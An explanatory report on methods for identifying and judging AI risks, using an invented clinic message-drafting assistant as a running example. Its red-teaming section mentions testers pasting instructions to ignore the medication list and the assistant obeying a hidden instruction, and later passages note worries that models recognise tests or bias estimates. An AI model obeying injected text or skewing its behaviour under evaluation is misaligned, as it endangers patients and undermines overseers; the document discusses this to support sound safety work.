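1. List what the system has to do. One function is to state the patient's current dose when the patient asks for it.
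2. Identify how the function could fail. The draft states an old dose.
3. Describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. The patient takes twice the amount the doctor now wants, which scores 9.
4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs. A doctor changed the prescription after the nightly copy, which scores 3.
5. List the controls and score detection. A clinician reads the draft, but an old dose looks perfectly normal, so this scores 7.
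6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number: 9 × 3 × 7 = 189.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but the multiplication only makes sense if a high score means that a failure is hard to detect. Otherwise, the failures that staff catch most easily would go to the top of the list. If the clinic displayed the date of the last prescription change beside every dose, the detection score might fall from 7 to 3 and the total to 81.

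Failures with the same total can also differ in severity. If drafts often leave out the clinic's telephone number, that might score 3 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which again makes 189. Few people would consider a missing telephone number as bad as a double dose, so the team should look at the severity scores separately before it ranks the failures. The reliability of such scores is part of the wider problem of estimating risk.

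Fishbone analysis works backwards from a bad outcome. The team writes the outcome, for example "patient follows an outdated dose", at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each group of possible causes. The clinic's entries would be the nightly copy under "data", clinicians skimming under "people", a screen that shows no dates under "equipment", and a manager who expects 20 replies an hour under "organisation". The team then asks what caused each entry. Koessler and Schuett consider the method useful for highly uncertain AI risks, because a team can often imagine the consequence before it understands the cause. A team can use the method only for outcomes that someone has already thought of.

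Both methods are poorly suited to causes that reinforce each other. Suppose the assistant is nearly always right, so clinicians come to trust it and approve drafts faster. The manager notices and raises the target from 20 replies an hour to 30, which leaves even less time for reading. An FMEA team that examined the model, the records link and the clinician separately could find each of them working as expected. A fishbone would show "clinicians skim" and "target too high" on different bones, with no line between them. Koessler and Schuett also consider fishbones unsuitable for non-linear interactions, such as competition between companies.

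### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed in the early 2000s that safety comes from how all the parts of a system interact, including its people and managers. She and John Thomas turned this idea into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aviation, rail and the car industry now use. In STPA, an accident is a failure of control, meaning that someone or something that was supposed to keep the system within safe limits did not, perhaps because they had wrong information.

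The STPA handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, whereas Guide 51 defines it as a potential source of harm. In the clinic, the nightly copy is a hazard under the Guide 51 definition. Under STPA, the hazard is the situation in which a patient has a reply from the clinic that contradicts the current prescription. An organisation that uses both methods should mark which definition applies to each entry in its register.

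The analysis has four steps.

To **define the purpose** of the analysis, the team lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, the system boundary, and the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the clinic, the main loss is injury to a patient, and the hazard is a reply that contradicts the current prescription. The team then restates the hazard as a safety constraint: the clinic must not send such a reply.

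Analysts draw the **control structure**, a diagram of each controller, what it controls and the feedback it gets. A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. The clinic manager sets the hourly target and gets a count of replies sent as feedback. The clinician approves, edits or discards drafts, and the feedback is the text of the draft. The clinician also guides the patient's treatment through the replies, but gets feedback only if the patient writes again. For each controller, the diagram also shows how it makes decisions and what it takes the current situation to be.

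**Find the unsafe control actions.** The team takes every control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists them as not providing the action, providing it when it causes a hazard, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and providing it for the wrong length of time. For "approve a draft", the results are:

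| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | Nobody approves a reply telling a patient to stop a drug that is causing a dangerous reaction |
| Provided | The clinician approves a draft with an outdated dose |
| Wrong time or order | The clinician approves a correct draft, but only after the doctor has changed the prescription again |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because approval is a single click |

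According to Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, a complete unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the control action, its type, the context and the link to the hazard. For the outdated dose, the clinician (controller) provides (type) approval of a draft (control action) when a doctor has changed the dose since the last nightly copy (context), which leaves the patient with instructions that contradict the current prescription (link to the hazard).

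The team asks why a competent clinician would send a draft with an outdated dose. Perhaps the clinician believes the assistant reads live records, and nothing on the screen suggests otherwise. Perhaps the clinician has learned to read closely only when a draft looks odd, and an old dose looks normal. The manager sees only a count of replies, which goes up when clinicians stop reading, so the manager has reason to raise the target. Each of these explanations, called loss scenarios, leads to a requirement. The assistant must fetch the current prescription before it mentions a dose, the screen must show when the dose last changed, and the manager must receive error rates from a sample of sent replies as well as the count.

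Nothing broke down in these scenarios. The copy ran on schedule, the model reproduced the dose faithfully, the clinician met the target and the manager responded to the figures. The analysis also shows that the detection score of 7 in the FMEA table was based on the clinician having a certain amount of time to read, and that this time shrinks as staff come to trust the assistant.

STPA also has weaknesses. It does not estimate likelihoods, so the clinic gets a long list of scenarios with no ranking. Its results depend on the diagram, and if the team had left out the manager, they would have missed the rising target. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add that engineers have mostly used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people disagree about many harms from AI. STPA cannot determine whether a correct but cold reply to a frightened patient counts as a loss, so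 the clinic has to decide.

### Studies of these methods on AI

Researchers have tried FMEA and STPA on AI systems, mostly in small studies without a comparison group. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Most began an assessment by reading about related technologies and brainstorming possible harms, alone or in a group. Four of the companies had formal review teams. After a product launched, the interviewees had no rigorous way to find harms and relied on reports from users, journalists and outside auditors.

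In the second half of each interview, the researchers spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. They discussed each method for ten minutes and varied the order between interviews. The interviewees thought the methods could give their work a useful structure but expected trouble fitting them into a fast-moving industry. None of the interviewees was an expert in safety engineering, so the study records first impressions and cannot show whether the methods find more hazards. Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Martelaro and others, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine-learning systems.

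Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three real projects. One was a Dutch system that predicts sepsis in premature babies and leaves the decision to a clinician, which makes it the closest of the three to the patient-message assistant. Another was a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to inject and acts without a human decision. The third covered image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers' access varied a lot. They had one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system, monthly meetings over eight months for the insulin program, and eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people for the image generators.

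The researchers found that STPA's steps and concepts apply to AI but need adapting, because analysts have to ask different questions about a simple statistical model than about an opaque image generator. They published their adaptations as a guideline called PHASE. In their view, the method's main benefits are that it detects hazards that build up from several small problems and traces each harm back to someone who can act on it. However, they judged the method from their own experience of using it, which is little evidence of what a clinic manager could achieve with a handbook and a few hours.

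Mylius finds that STPA can identify causes of harm from frontier AI that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius also describes a pilot in which Google applied STPA to the reliability of its services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Google judged that knowing about these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, Google was assessing its own pilot in hindsight, and the pilot concerned conventional reliability more than harm from AI.

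The evidence supports using STPA where people and software share a decision, as in the clinic. It does not yet show that STPA works better than a well-run HAZOP or FMEA on the same AI system. To test this, researchers would have to give one system to several teams, each using a different method, and count the real hazards each team found.

### Language models as assistants

Filling in tables of guidewords and control actions is slow and repetitive, so it suits a language model. Mylius argues that a systematic method lets language models do more of the analysis, leaving less for human experts to do. The clinic could give a model its control diagram and ask for four entries for each control action. Its staff would then delete the impossible entries and look for gaps.

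Omissions in a model's hazard analysis are much harder to spot than confabulated hazards. A model can confabulate a hazard as easily as a test result, but a clinician will probably notice if the analysis mentions equipment the clinic does not own. The model also has only the information people give it, so if nobody mentions the nightly copy, it will probably produce a plausible analysis of a clinic with live records. The staff should therefore draw up their own list of hazards before they read the model's.

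When many organisations use one algorithm to make important decisions, which NIST calls "algorithmic monoculture", they are all exposed to the same failure. Hazard analysis could have a similar problem. If a hundred clinics asked one model to find their hazards, they would tend to overlook the same ones, and comparing their results would not help them. A fair trial of an AI assistant would therefore count the hazards it missed as well as those it found, and compare people working with it to people working without it.

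### Incident databases

The methods so far rely on what a team can imagine or work out, but a team can also search incident databases, which record what has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database had more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm when Slattery and colleagues counted, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Risk Repository lets users sort real incidents by type of risk, severity and the number of people affected. The clinic would search for incidents involving medical chatbots and automated messages and, for each one, ask what would stop the same thing from happening at the clinic.

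Researchers have also built taxonomies from real incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository added two such taxonomies in December 2025. Li and colleagues classified 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie, at the American research organisation MITRE, used 135 incidents with chatbots and linked the risks to mitigations. For a clinic whose assistant is essentially a chatbot with a human editor, the MITRE list is probably a better starting point than a general one.

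Incident reports are a biased sample. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted the most attention, which are not necessarily the most likely or the most severe. For example, a chatbot that insults a customer makes the news, but a patient who takes the wrong dose for two days, feels unwell and recovers may never find out that an AI system drafted the instructions. An assessor can use a database as proof that something can happen, but should not treat the number of reports as a measure of how often it does.

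The clinic can fill part of this gap itself. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends reporting near misses as well as serious incidents, and asks developers and deployers to share what they learn. Each dose that a clinician corrects in a draft is a near miss. If a review screen logged these corrections, the clinic would soon have more relevant cases than any public database, though the log would omit errors that clinicians failed to notice.

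### Asking the people affected

Patients and staff know things that the assessors do not. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to engage stakeholders for each system to identify possible benefits and harms, with attention to vulnerable groups, bias, personal information and decisions about individuals. It also asks organisations to continue this throughout the system's life and to give people the skills and tools they need to provide meaningful feedback. ISO/IEC add that stakeholders can help spot problems with the data, including cases where a person is an outlier.

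The clinic might invite a few patients to bring messages they have sent, show them the assistant's drafts, and ask what they would do after reading each one. A woman who writes on behalf of her father could point out that the assistant addresses her as the patient and may give doses for the wrong person. A man with limited English may read "take as needed" to mean he should take the drug whenever he is hungry. The clinic should talk to its staff separately from their managers. A nurse might then admit that she reads the draft first and the patient's message only if something seems wrong.

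Organisations consult affected people less than the guidance suggests they should. Many of the practitioners in the 2022 interviews wanted to involve communities but could do so only when resources allowed, and one product manager described the resources needed to find outsiders and explain the project to them. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that involving affected people leads to fairer definitions of the problem, but find that methods for doing so remain limited or underused. People can also report only what they can see, so patients who believe that a clinician wrote every word, for example, will not complain about the assistant.

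### Trying to make the system fail

In open-ended adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system do something harmful. Barrett and colleagues recommend using it on general-purpose models to discover dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other properties that nobody designed. It suits language models because no one can predict from a model's design everything it might write.

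The clinic's testers could put a stroke symptom in the fourth paragraph of a message about parking. They could also switch languages halfway through a message, ask about a drug whose dose changed that morning, or paste in instructions to ignore the medication list. They should then send the assistant's drafts to clinicians during a normal shift, with no real patient at the other end, and count how many errors the clinicians miss. A red team that tested only the model would learn how often it drafts dangerous messages but not how often the clinic sends them.

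The results depend on the testers' time and imagination. One research manager in the 2022 interviews described having a month to build a set of adversarial tests by thinking of every keyword that might cause trouble, a process subject to human bias. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's test results, and that tests may not reveal everything a model can do. If the clinic's testers try 500 messages and find no dangerous drafts, the next patient's message could still produce one.

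Testers also find problems that nobody can yet measure. The clinic might once see the assistant obey an instruction hidden in a message, fail to reproduce it, and not know how often a patient would send such a message. Under NIST's rule about documenting unmeasured risks, the clinic should enter the problem in its risk register with the likelihood marked as unknown.

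## How do they judge how large a risk is and whether it is acceptable?

After listing its hazards, an organisation has to work out which ones to fix first. The clinic with the patient-message assistant has listed outdated doses, leaked records and missing telephone numbers. It now has to estimate how much harm each could do and decide which it can accept. These judgements are separate because better data can improve the estimates but cannot settle how many injured patients are too many.

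### Risk matrices

The most familiar tool for estimating risk is the risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor chooses a label for each, such as "unlikely" and "major", and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. A matrix needs no data and takes minutes to learn, which helps explain its popularity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk matrices, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists uses in fields from terrorism to highway construction but finds little research on whether matrices improve decisions.

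One of Cox's objections is that a matrix can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the matrix cuts each at 0.5, which makes four cells. A risk in the upper half of both scales rates "high", a risk in the upper half of only one rates "medium", and the rest rate "low". If the size of a risk is its likelihood times its severity, the matrix gives these results:

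| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Size | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.47 | Medium |
| B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Medium |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Risk A is nearly twice as large as B but gets a lower rating because its likelihood falls just below the cutoff. A matrix also hides differences within a cell. A catastrophe that is certain to happen, at 1.0 on both scales, would share a cell with B despite being almost four times as large. Adding rows and columns makes these errors smaller, but every new boundary creates new pairs like A and B. Cox finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reproduces a case from Cox in which a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak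 hazards in the wrong order.

Risks C and D illustrate a worse problem. Suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard an organisation faces, so more serious harms are less likely. Every hazard rated "low" then has a size above 0.125, and every hazard rated "medium" has a size below it. The matrix ranks every pair of one low and one medium hazard backwards, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right. This is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some risks, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in plain language. Real hazards rarely fit this line exactly, but more serious harms are often rarer because organisations work hardest to prevent the harms that frighten them most. In the clinic, for example, drafts often omit the telephone number but seldom double a dose.

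Cox's argument depends on measuring the size of a risk as likelihood times severity. Someone who thinks one disaster is worse than many small injuries with the same total harm would reject some of his rankings. Even so, an assessor who uses a matrix should write down what each label means in numbers, since two people can easily have different frequencies in mind when they choose "unlikely".

### Expected harm

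The usual numerical measure is expected harm. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk this way:

R = Σ p(ω) × L(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, p(ω) is its probability, and L(ω) is the loss it causes. Suppose 90% of patients who follow an outdated dose notice nothing, 9% feel ill for two days, and 1% spend ten days in hospital. (All the clinic's figures in this section are invented.) The expected harm per patient is 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.28 days of illness. Only one patient in a hundred goes to hospital, but those stays contribute more than a third of the total, so an analyst who left them out as unlikely would badly underestimate the risk.

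The sum relies on a value judgement that one ten-day hospital stay is exactly as bad as five two-day illnesses, and patients might disagree. An average can also hide the possibility of a catastrophe, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death. For severe risks, analysts should therefore report the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

### Event trees

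An organisation seldom knows the probability of a harm, but it may be able to estimate the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where a safeguard could succeed or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted outcome to its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a US study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975.

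The clinic could follow one branch of an event tree, from a changed prescription to an injury:

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A patient asks about a dose on the day a doctor changed it | 200 times a year | 150 to 250 |
| The draft states the old dose | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| The clinician approves the draft | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| The patient follows it | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
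| The wrong dose injures the patient | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.1 |

Each probability assumes that the steps above it have already happened. Multiplying the best estimates gives 200 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.54 injuries a year, or about one every two years. Multiplying the low values gives 0.02 injuries a year, and multiplying the high values gives 4.75, about 200 times as many.

Those extremes are unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are unrelated, about 90% of the results fall between 0.1 and 1.3 injuries a year.

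The errors may well be related. If the clinic has underestimated how far people trust the assistant, its estimates of clinicians' approval rate and patients' willingness to follow the reply will both be too low, and the true range will be wider than the simulated one. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these relationships quickly becomes laborious, since five estimates make ten pairs and ten estimates make 45.

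When a harm has several possible causes, the analyst can't add their probabilities, because more than one cause may occur. Two independent causes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 0.44, rather than 0.5.

The clinic can use the chain to compare controls even if it doubts the total. If the assistant fetched the current prescription before mentioning a dose, the chance of an old dose in the draft might fall from 0.9 to 0.05, and injuries from 0.54 a year to 0.03. A warning on the review screen that halved the clinicians' errors would cut injuries to 0.27 a year. But the chain covers only one route to harm, and the assistant could injure patients in other ways that nobody has analyzed.

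Advanced AI makes that omission more serious. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can break a power network into parts with known failure rates, whereas a neural network is harder to divide this way and may fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors using their framework work forward from an AI system's features to its possible effects on society, and back from those effects to the features. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions behind each choice. The framework offers no evidence that two teams would choose the same bands. Still, a band such as "between one injury in ten years and one a year" describes what the clinic knows more fairly than "0.54" does.

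### Asking experts

The clinic could get most of its figures from its own records. Rare or new events have no records, so analysts ask experts for estimates, a practice called expert elicitation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, and the analysts combine the second set of estimates. The nuclear industry also relies on expert elicitation.

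In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this method on one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company tries to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the probability of success at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five hacking exercises from Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The fastest human teams had needed between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these exercises. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its language model could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

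The experts estimated that the models of early 2025 would raise the probability to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest exercise, three experts in one discussion group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other both gave 38%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a great deal. The other group thought that tidy exercises reveal little about real malware development, where many problems interact.

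The average of those five estimates is 58%, more than ten points away from what any of the experts believed. A reader who saw only the average would miss the most useful finding, that the answer depends on how well the exercises represent real attacks. The discussions may also have brought the experts' estimates closer together. On another exercise, one expert moved from 40% to 55% in a group whose other members had said 55% and 60%. The pilot had seven participants, two of whom were excluded for misreading the question, and allowed 15 minutes for each exercise, so it is better evidence of how experts disagree than of how likely the attack is.

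In the later *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled whole attacks in nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. To calculate the risk in each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated the risk without AI, then how much AI would change each factor, an effect researchers call "uplift".

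The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers. AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced the damage in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The reduction may therefore reflect the method more than AI's effect on cybercrime.

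In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be about 3% of its proper value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

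Jackson and colleagues also object that simulated experts come from the same kind of technology whose risk they are estimating. A capable model might recognise what an estimate is for and bias it. Simulated experts make it practical to fill in thousands of values, but the ransomware result suggests that a human should at least check the quantities.

These estimates also become outdated quickly. The best model in the December 2025 study could solve 55% of Cybench. Seven months later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded the benchmark because models were solving about 93% of it.

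Anterola and colleagues also multiply the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which leave out most of the world and victims who never complain, came to $16.6 billion. Starting from that figure would make the baseline about 30 times smaller.

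The researchers use a baseline of $500 billion and their own illustrative values for the other factors. They calculate that, to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, the developer of a model able to carry out a whole intrusion would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5% of what an openly available service allows. The 1.5% figure is rough because it depends on the baseline and those illustrative values. Their broader conclusion, that open access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, holds even at the bottom of the baseline's range.

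### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

In their pilot, Murray and colleagues describe AI models' capabilities as "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". A test of what a model can do doesn't show how many people will use it that way, whether anyone will stop them, or how much damage will follow.

Suppose a test finds a dangerous error in 2% of the assistant's drafts, and two clinics each use the assistant for 50,000 drafts a year. Each clinic will get 1,000 dangerous drafts. If clinicians at the first clinic catch 95% of them, 50 will reach patients, but if tired clinicians at the second catch only half, 500 will. The risk is ten times higher at the second clinic, even though the test score is the same. As Banerjee and Raju put it more formally, the probability of each outcome depends on where and how people use an AI model, so risk is not a property of the model in isolation.

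If 500 typical messages produce no dangerous drafts, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. There could still be up to about 300 dangerous drafts in 50,000. The calculation doesn't work if the testers wrote unusual messages to provoke errors, because the rate for those messages can't be assumed to hold in a normal week.

Tests of the most capable models often use small samples because each attempt is long and expensive. Anterola and colleagues report on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model had done this before 2026, so the results are strong evidence of a new ability. But 2 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 56%, and success rates rise when a model has more computing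 power for each attempt.

Test scores can be too low or too high. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop of 22 experts worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. They also expected benchmarks to be most useful when designed for a particular chain of events. For the clinic, the trial with clinicians on a normal shift comes closest to this, because it measures the third line of the event tree.

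### Rules for accepting a risk

The organisation then compares its estimate of the risk with the risk tolerance it set in advance. Barrett and colleagues list setting this tolerance as one of their high-priority steps for developers of general-purpose models. They also cite NIST's advice that an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage those risks.

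Suppose the clinic's limit is one injury a year. The best estimate, 0.54, is below the limit, but the top of the range, 1.3, is above it. A limit therefore needs to specify which figure must fall below it. Ziosi and colleagues note that, under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should include a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later changes in the system, and safeguards that fail. With such a margin, the clinic would have to add a control before using the assistant.

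The organisation also has to consider how its risks add up. Thirty independent risks that each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious incident in a year may look acceptable individually, but together they have a 26% chance of causing at least one. Banerjee and Raju propose a fixed risk budget, which the organisation divides among the parts of a system. If the clinic allowed 0.5 injuries a year for outdated doses and 0.5 for everything else, injuries from outdated doses would exceed their share. The approach works less well when the harms are of different kinds, since there is no agreed way to add a privacy breach to an overdose.

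#### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety regulators often use a rule called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It separates risks that nothing can justify from those low enough to accept without further work, with a wide range in between. An organisation has to keep reducing a risk in that range as long as the next reduction is reasonably practicable.

Although 0.54 injuries a year is below the clinic's limit of one, the clinic could not use that as a reason to stop reducing the risk. It would clearly have to add a warning to the review screen if doing so cost $5,000 and prevented 0.27 injuries a year. It could more easily defend not hiring a pharmacist for $120,000 a year to prevent another 0.1. The rule's weakness is the word "reasonably", because the organisation that pays for a control is usually the first to judge whether it is worth the money.

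#### No worse than the existing system

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing one. If clinicians injured 0.3 patients a year through dose errors when they wrote every reply themselves, the assistant would fail at 0.54 injuries a year and pass at 0.27. The rule is easy to explain, and the clinic can apply it without deciding what an injury is worth.

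It also allows existing problems to continue. The retailer's ranking software would pass even if it rejected as many applicants with career breaks as the retailer's managers used to. A related rule lets an organisation offset a higher risk in one place with a lower risk elsewhere. The clinic could then accept more errors for patients who write in a second language if it made fewer for everyone else, but those patients might reasonably disagree that this was an improvement.

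#### Weighing costs against benefits

A cost-benefit analysis compares a system's expected losses with its expected gains. If the assistant saves $200,000 a year in staff time and the clinic values an injury at $100,000, the expected cost of 0.54 injuries is $54,000, so the assistant is worthwhile by this calculation. However, the clinic keeps the savings while the patients suffer the injuries.

The method makes people consider what they lose by refusing a system, such as faster replies to patients who are in pain. But Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on an international standard for risk assessment techniques, say it is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. An alternative from climate planning is to test each option against many possible futures and choose one that performs tolerably in most of them. The clinic might then prefer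 to fetch live prescriptions, because that prevents most of the injuries whether or not its clinicians are careful.

### Marginal risk and its drifting baseline

Many developers of frontier AI judge a new model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. This makes sense because if criminals can already get the same help from a search engine, withholding the model prevents little harm.

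How large a risk appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, and competitors' models as baselines. Suppose each new model raises a risk by 5%, and its developer compares it only with the previous model. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start. Comparison with competitors makes this worse, because each company can use the others' latest releases as its new baseline.

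A fixed baseline would reveal the growth, but it becomes harder to measure every year. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as attackers begin to use AI routinely, researchers will run out of data on attacks without it. They may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have the model with those who do not. In the meantime, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers who use marginal risk at least state how they define it and which baseline they chose. Developers also need an absolute limit, because the total risk may already be too high even if a single release does not make it worse.

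### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have absolute numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 1988 document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly this limit would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

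For British nuclear power, they cite a 2020 document from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

| | US aviation | UK nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing | Risk of death |
| Unit | Flight-hour | Plant-year |
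| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | No separate figure cited | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The aviation limit is per hour and the nuclear limits are per year, which contains 8,760 hours. A failure in an aircraft is also a different event from a death near a reactor, so the figures do not show that aviation is 100,000 times stricter. The form of the limits is a more useful comparison. Aviation has a single limit, while nuclear has two that are a hundredfold apart, and a rule such as ALARP can operate between them.

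AI developers could set numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but they would struggle to show that they had met them. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators can test components, look up failure rates and study decades of accidents. A developer that promised fewer than one catastrophe in a billion hours of use would have no comparable evidence. Most frontier developers instead set capability thresholds, which are easier to test but, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, use ability as a stand-in for risk.

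### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for using numbers is that they make it easier to see where experts' judgements differ. Two experts can agree that an AI model offers criminals "meaningful" help while one has 38% in mind and the other 75%. Once they write the figures down, they can look for the cause of the disagreement. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their cybercrime estimates despite the large uncertainties. Numbers can also be used to compare controls. Jackson and colleagues suggest that even when two risk models give very different totals, the same control may reduce the risk most in both, and that this can be enough to act on.

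Critics reply that decision-makers tend to remember the number and forget how uncertain it is. Participants in the 2026 workshop warned that an elaborate model built on sparse data may give a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in weak assumptions can alter the result. No one can check the most important estimates against experience, either. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

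If a model covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, its total is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A total above an organisation's limit is therefore a good reason to stop, but a total below the limit is weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues consider such figures useful for comparing controls but less suitable for proving that a system is safe.

Some harms cannot be adequately measured in numbers. The retailer can count how many qualified people its software rejects, but the count does not measure what is wrong with rejecting someone because she cared for a parent. Telling her that the error rate is within tolerance does not answer her complaint. Ziosi and colleagues report that some researchers propose thresholds for harms such as discrimination and deception, while others find serious conceptual problems in expressing rights in terms of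 risk. An organisation can reasonably count how often it violates a right, but it should not treat a low count as permission to continue.

### Who sets the tolerance when outsiders bear the harm?

One established way to set a risk tolerance is to calculate how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This makes sense for a company's investments, but if the clinic used it for risks to patients, it could accept more injuries the more money it had.

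Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the FAA, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A manufacturer under commercial pressure therefore cannot loosen the limit, and passengers do not have to compare airlines' risk tolerances. Voluntary AI standards usually have no comparable authority to set limits.

Some researchers propose giving the public a part in the decision, for example through panels of different stakeholder groups. The clinic could fairly easily show a panel of patients the estimate of 0.1 to 1.3 injuries a year, the expected improvement in reply times and the cost of each control, and ask what they would accept. Patients might tolerate more risk than the managers expect if the alternative is waiting a week for an answer, or they might insist on live prescriptions whatever the cost.

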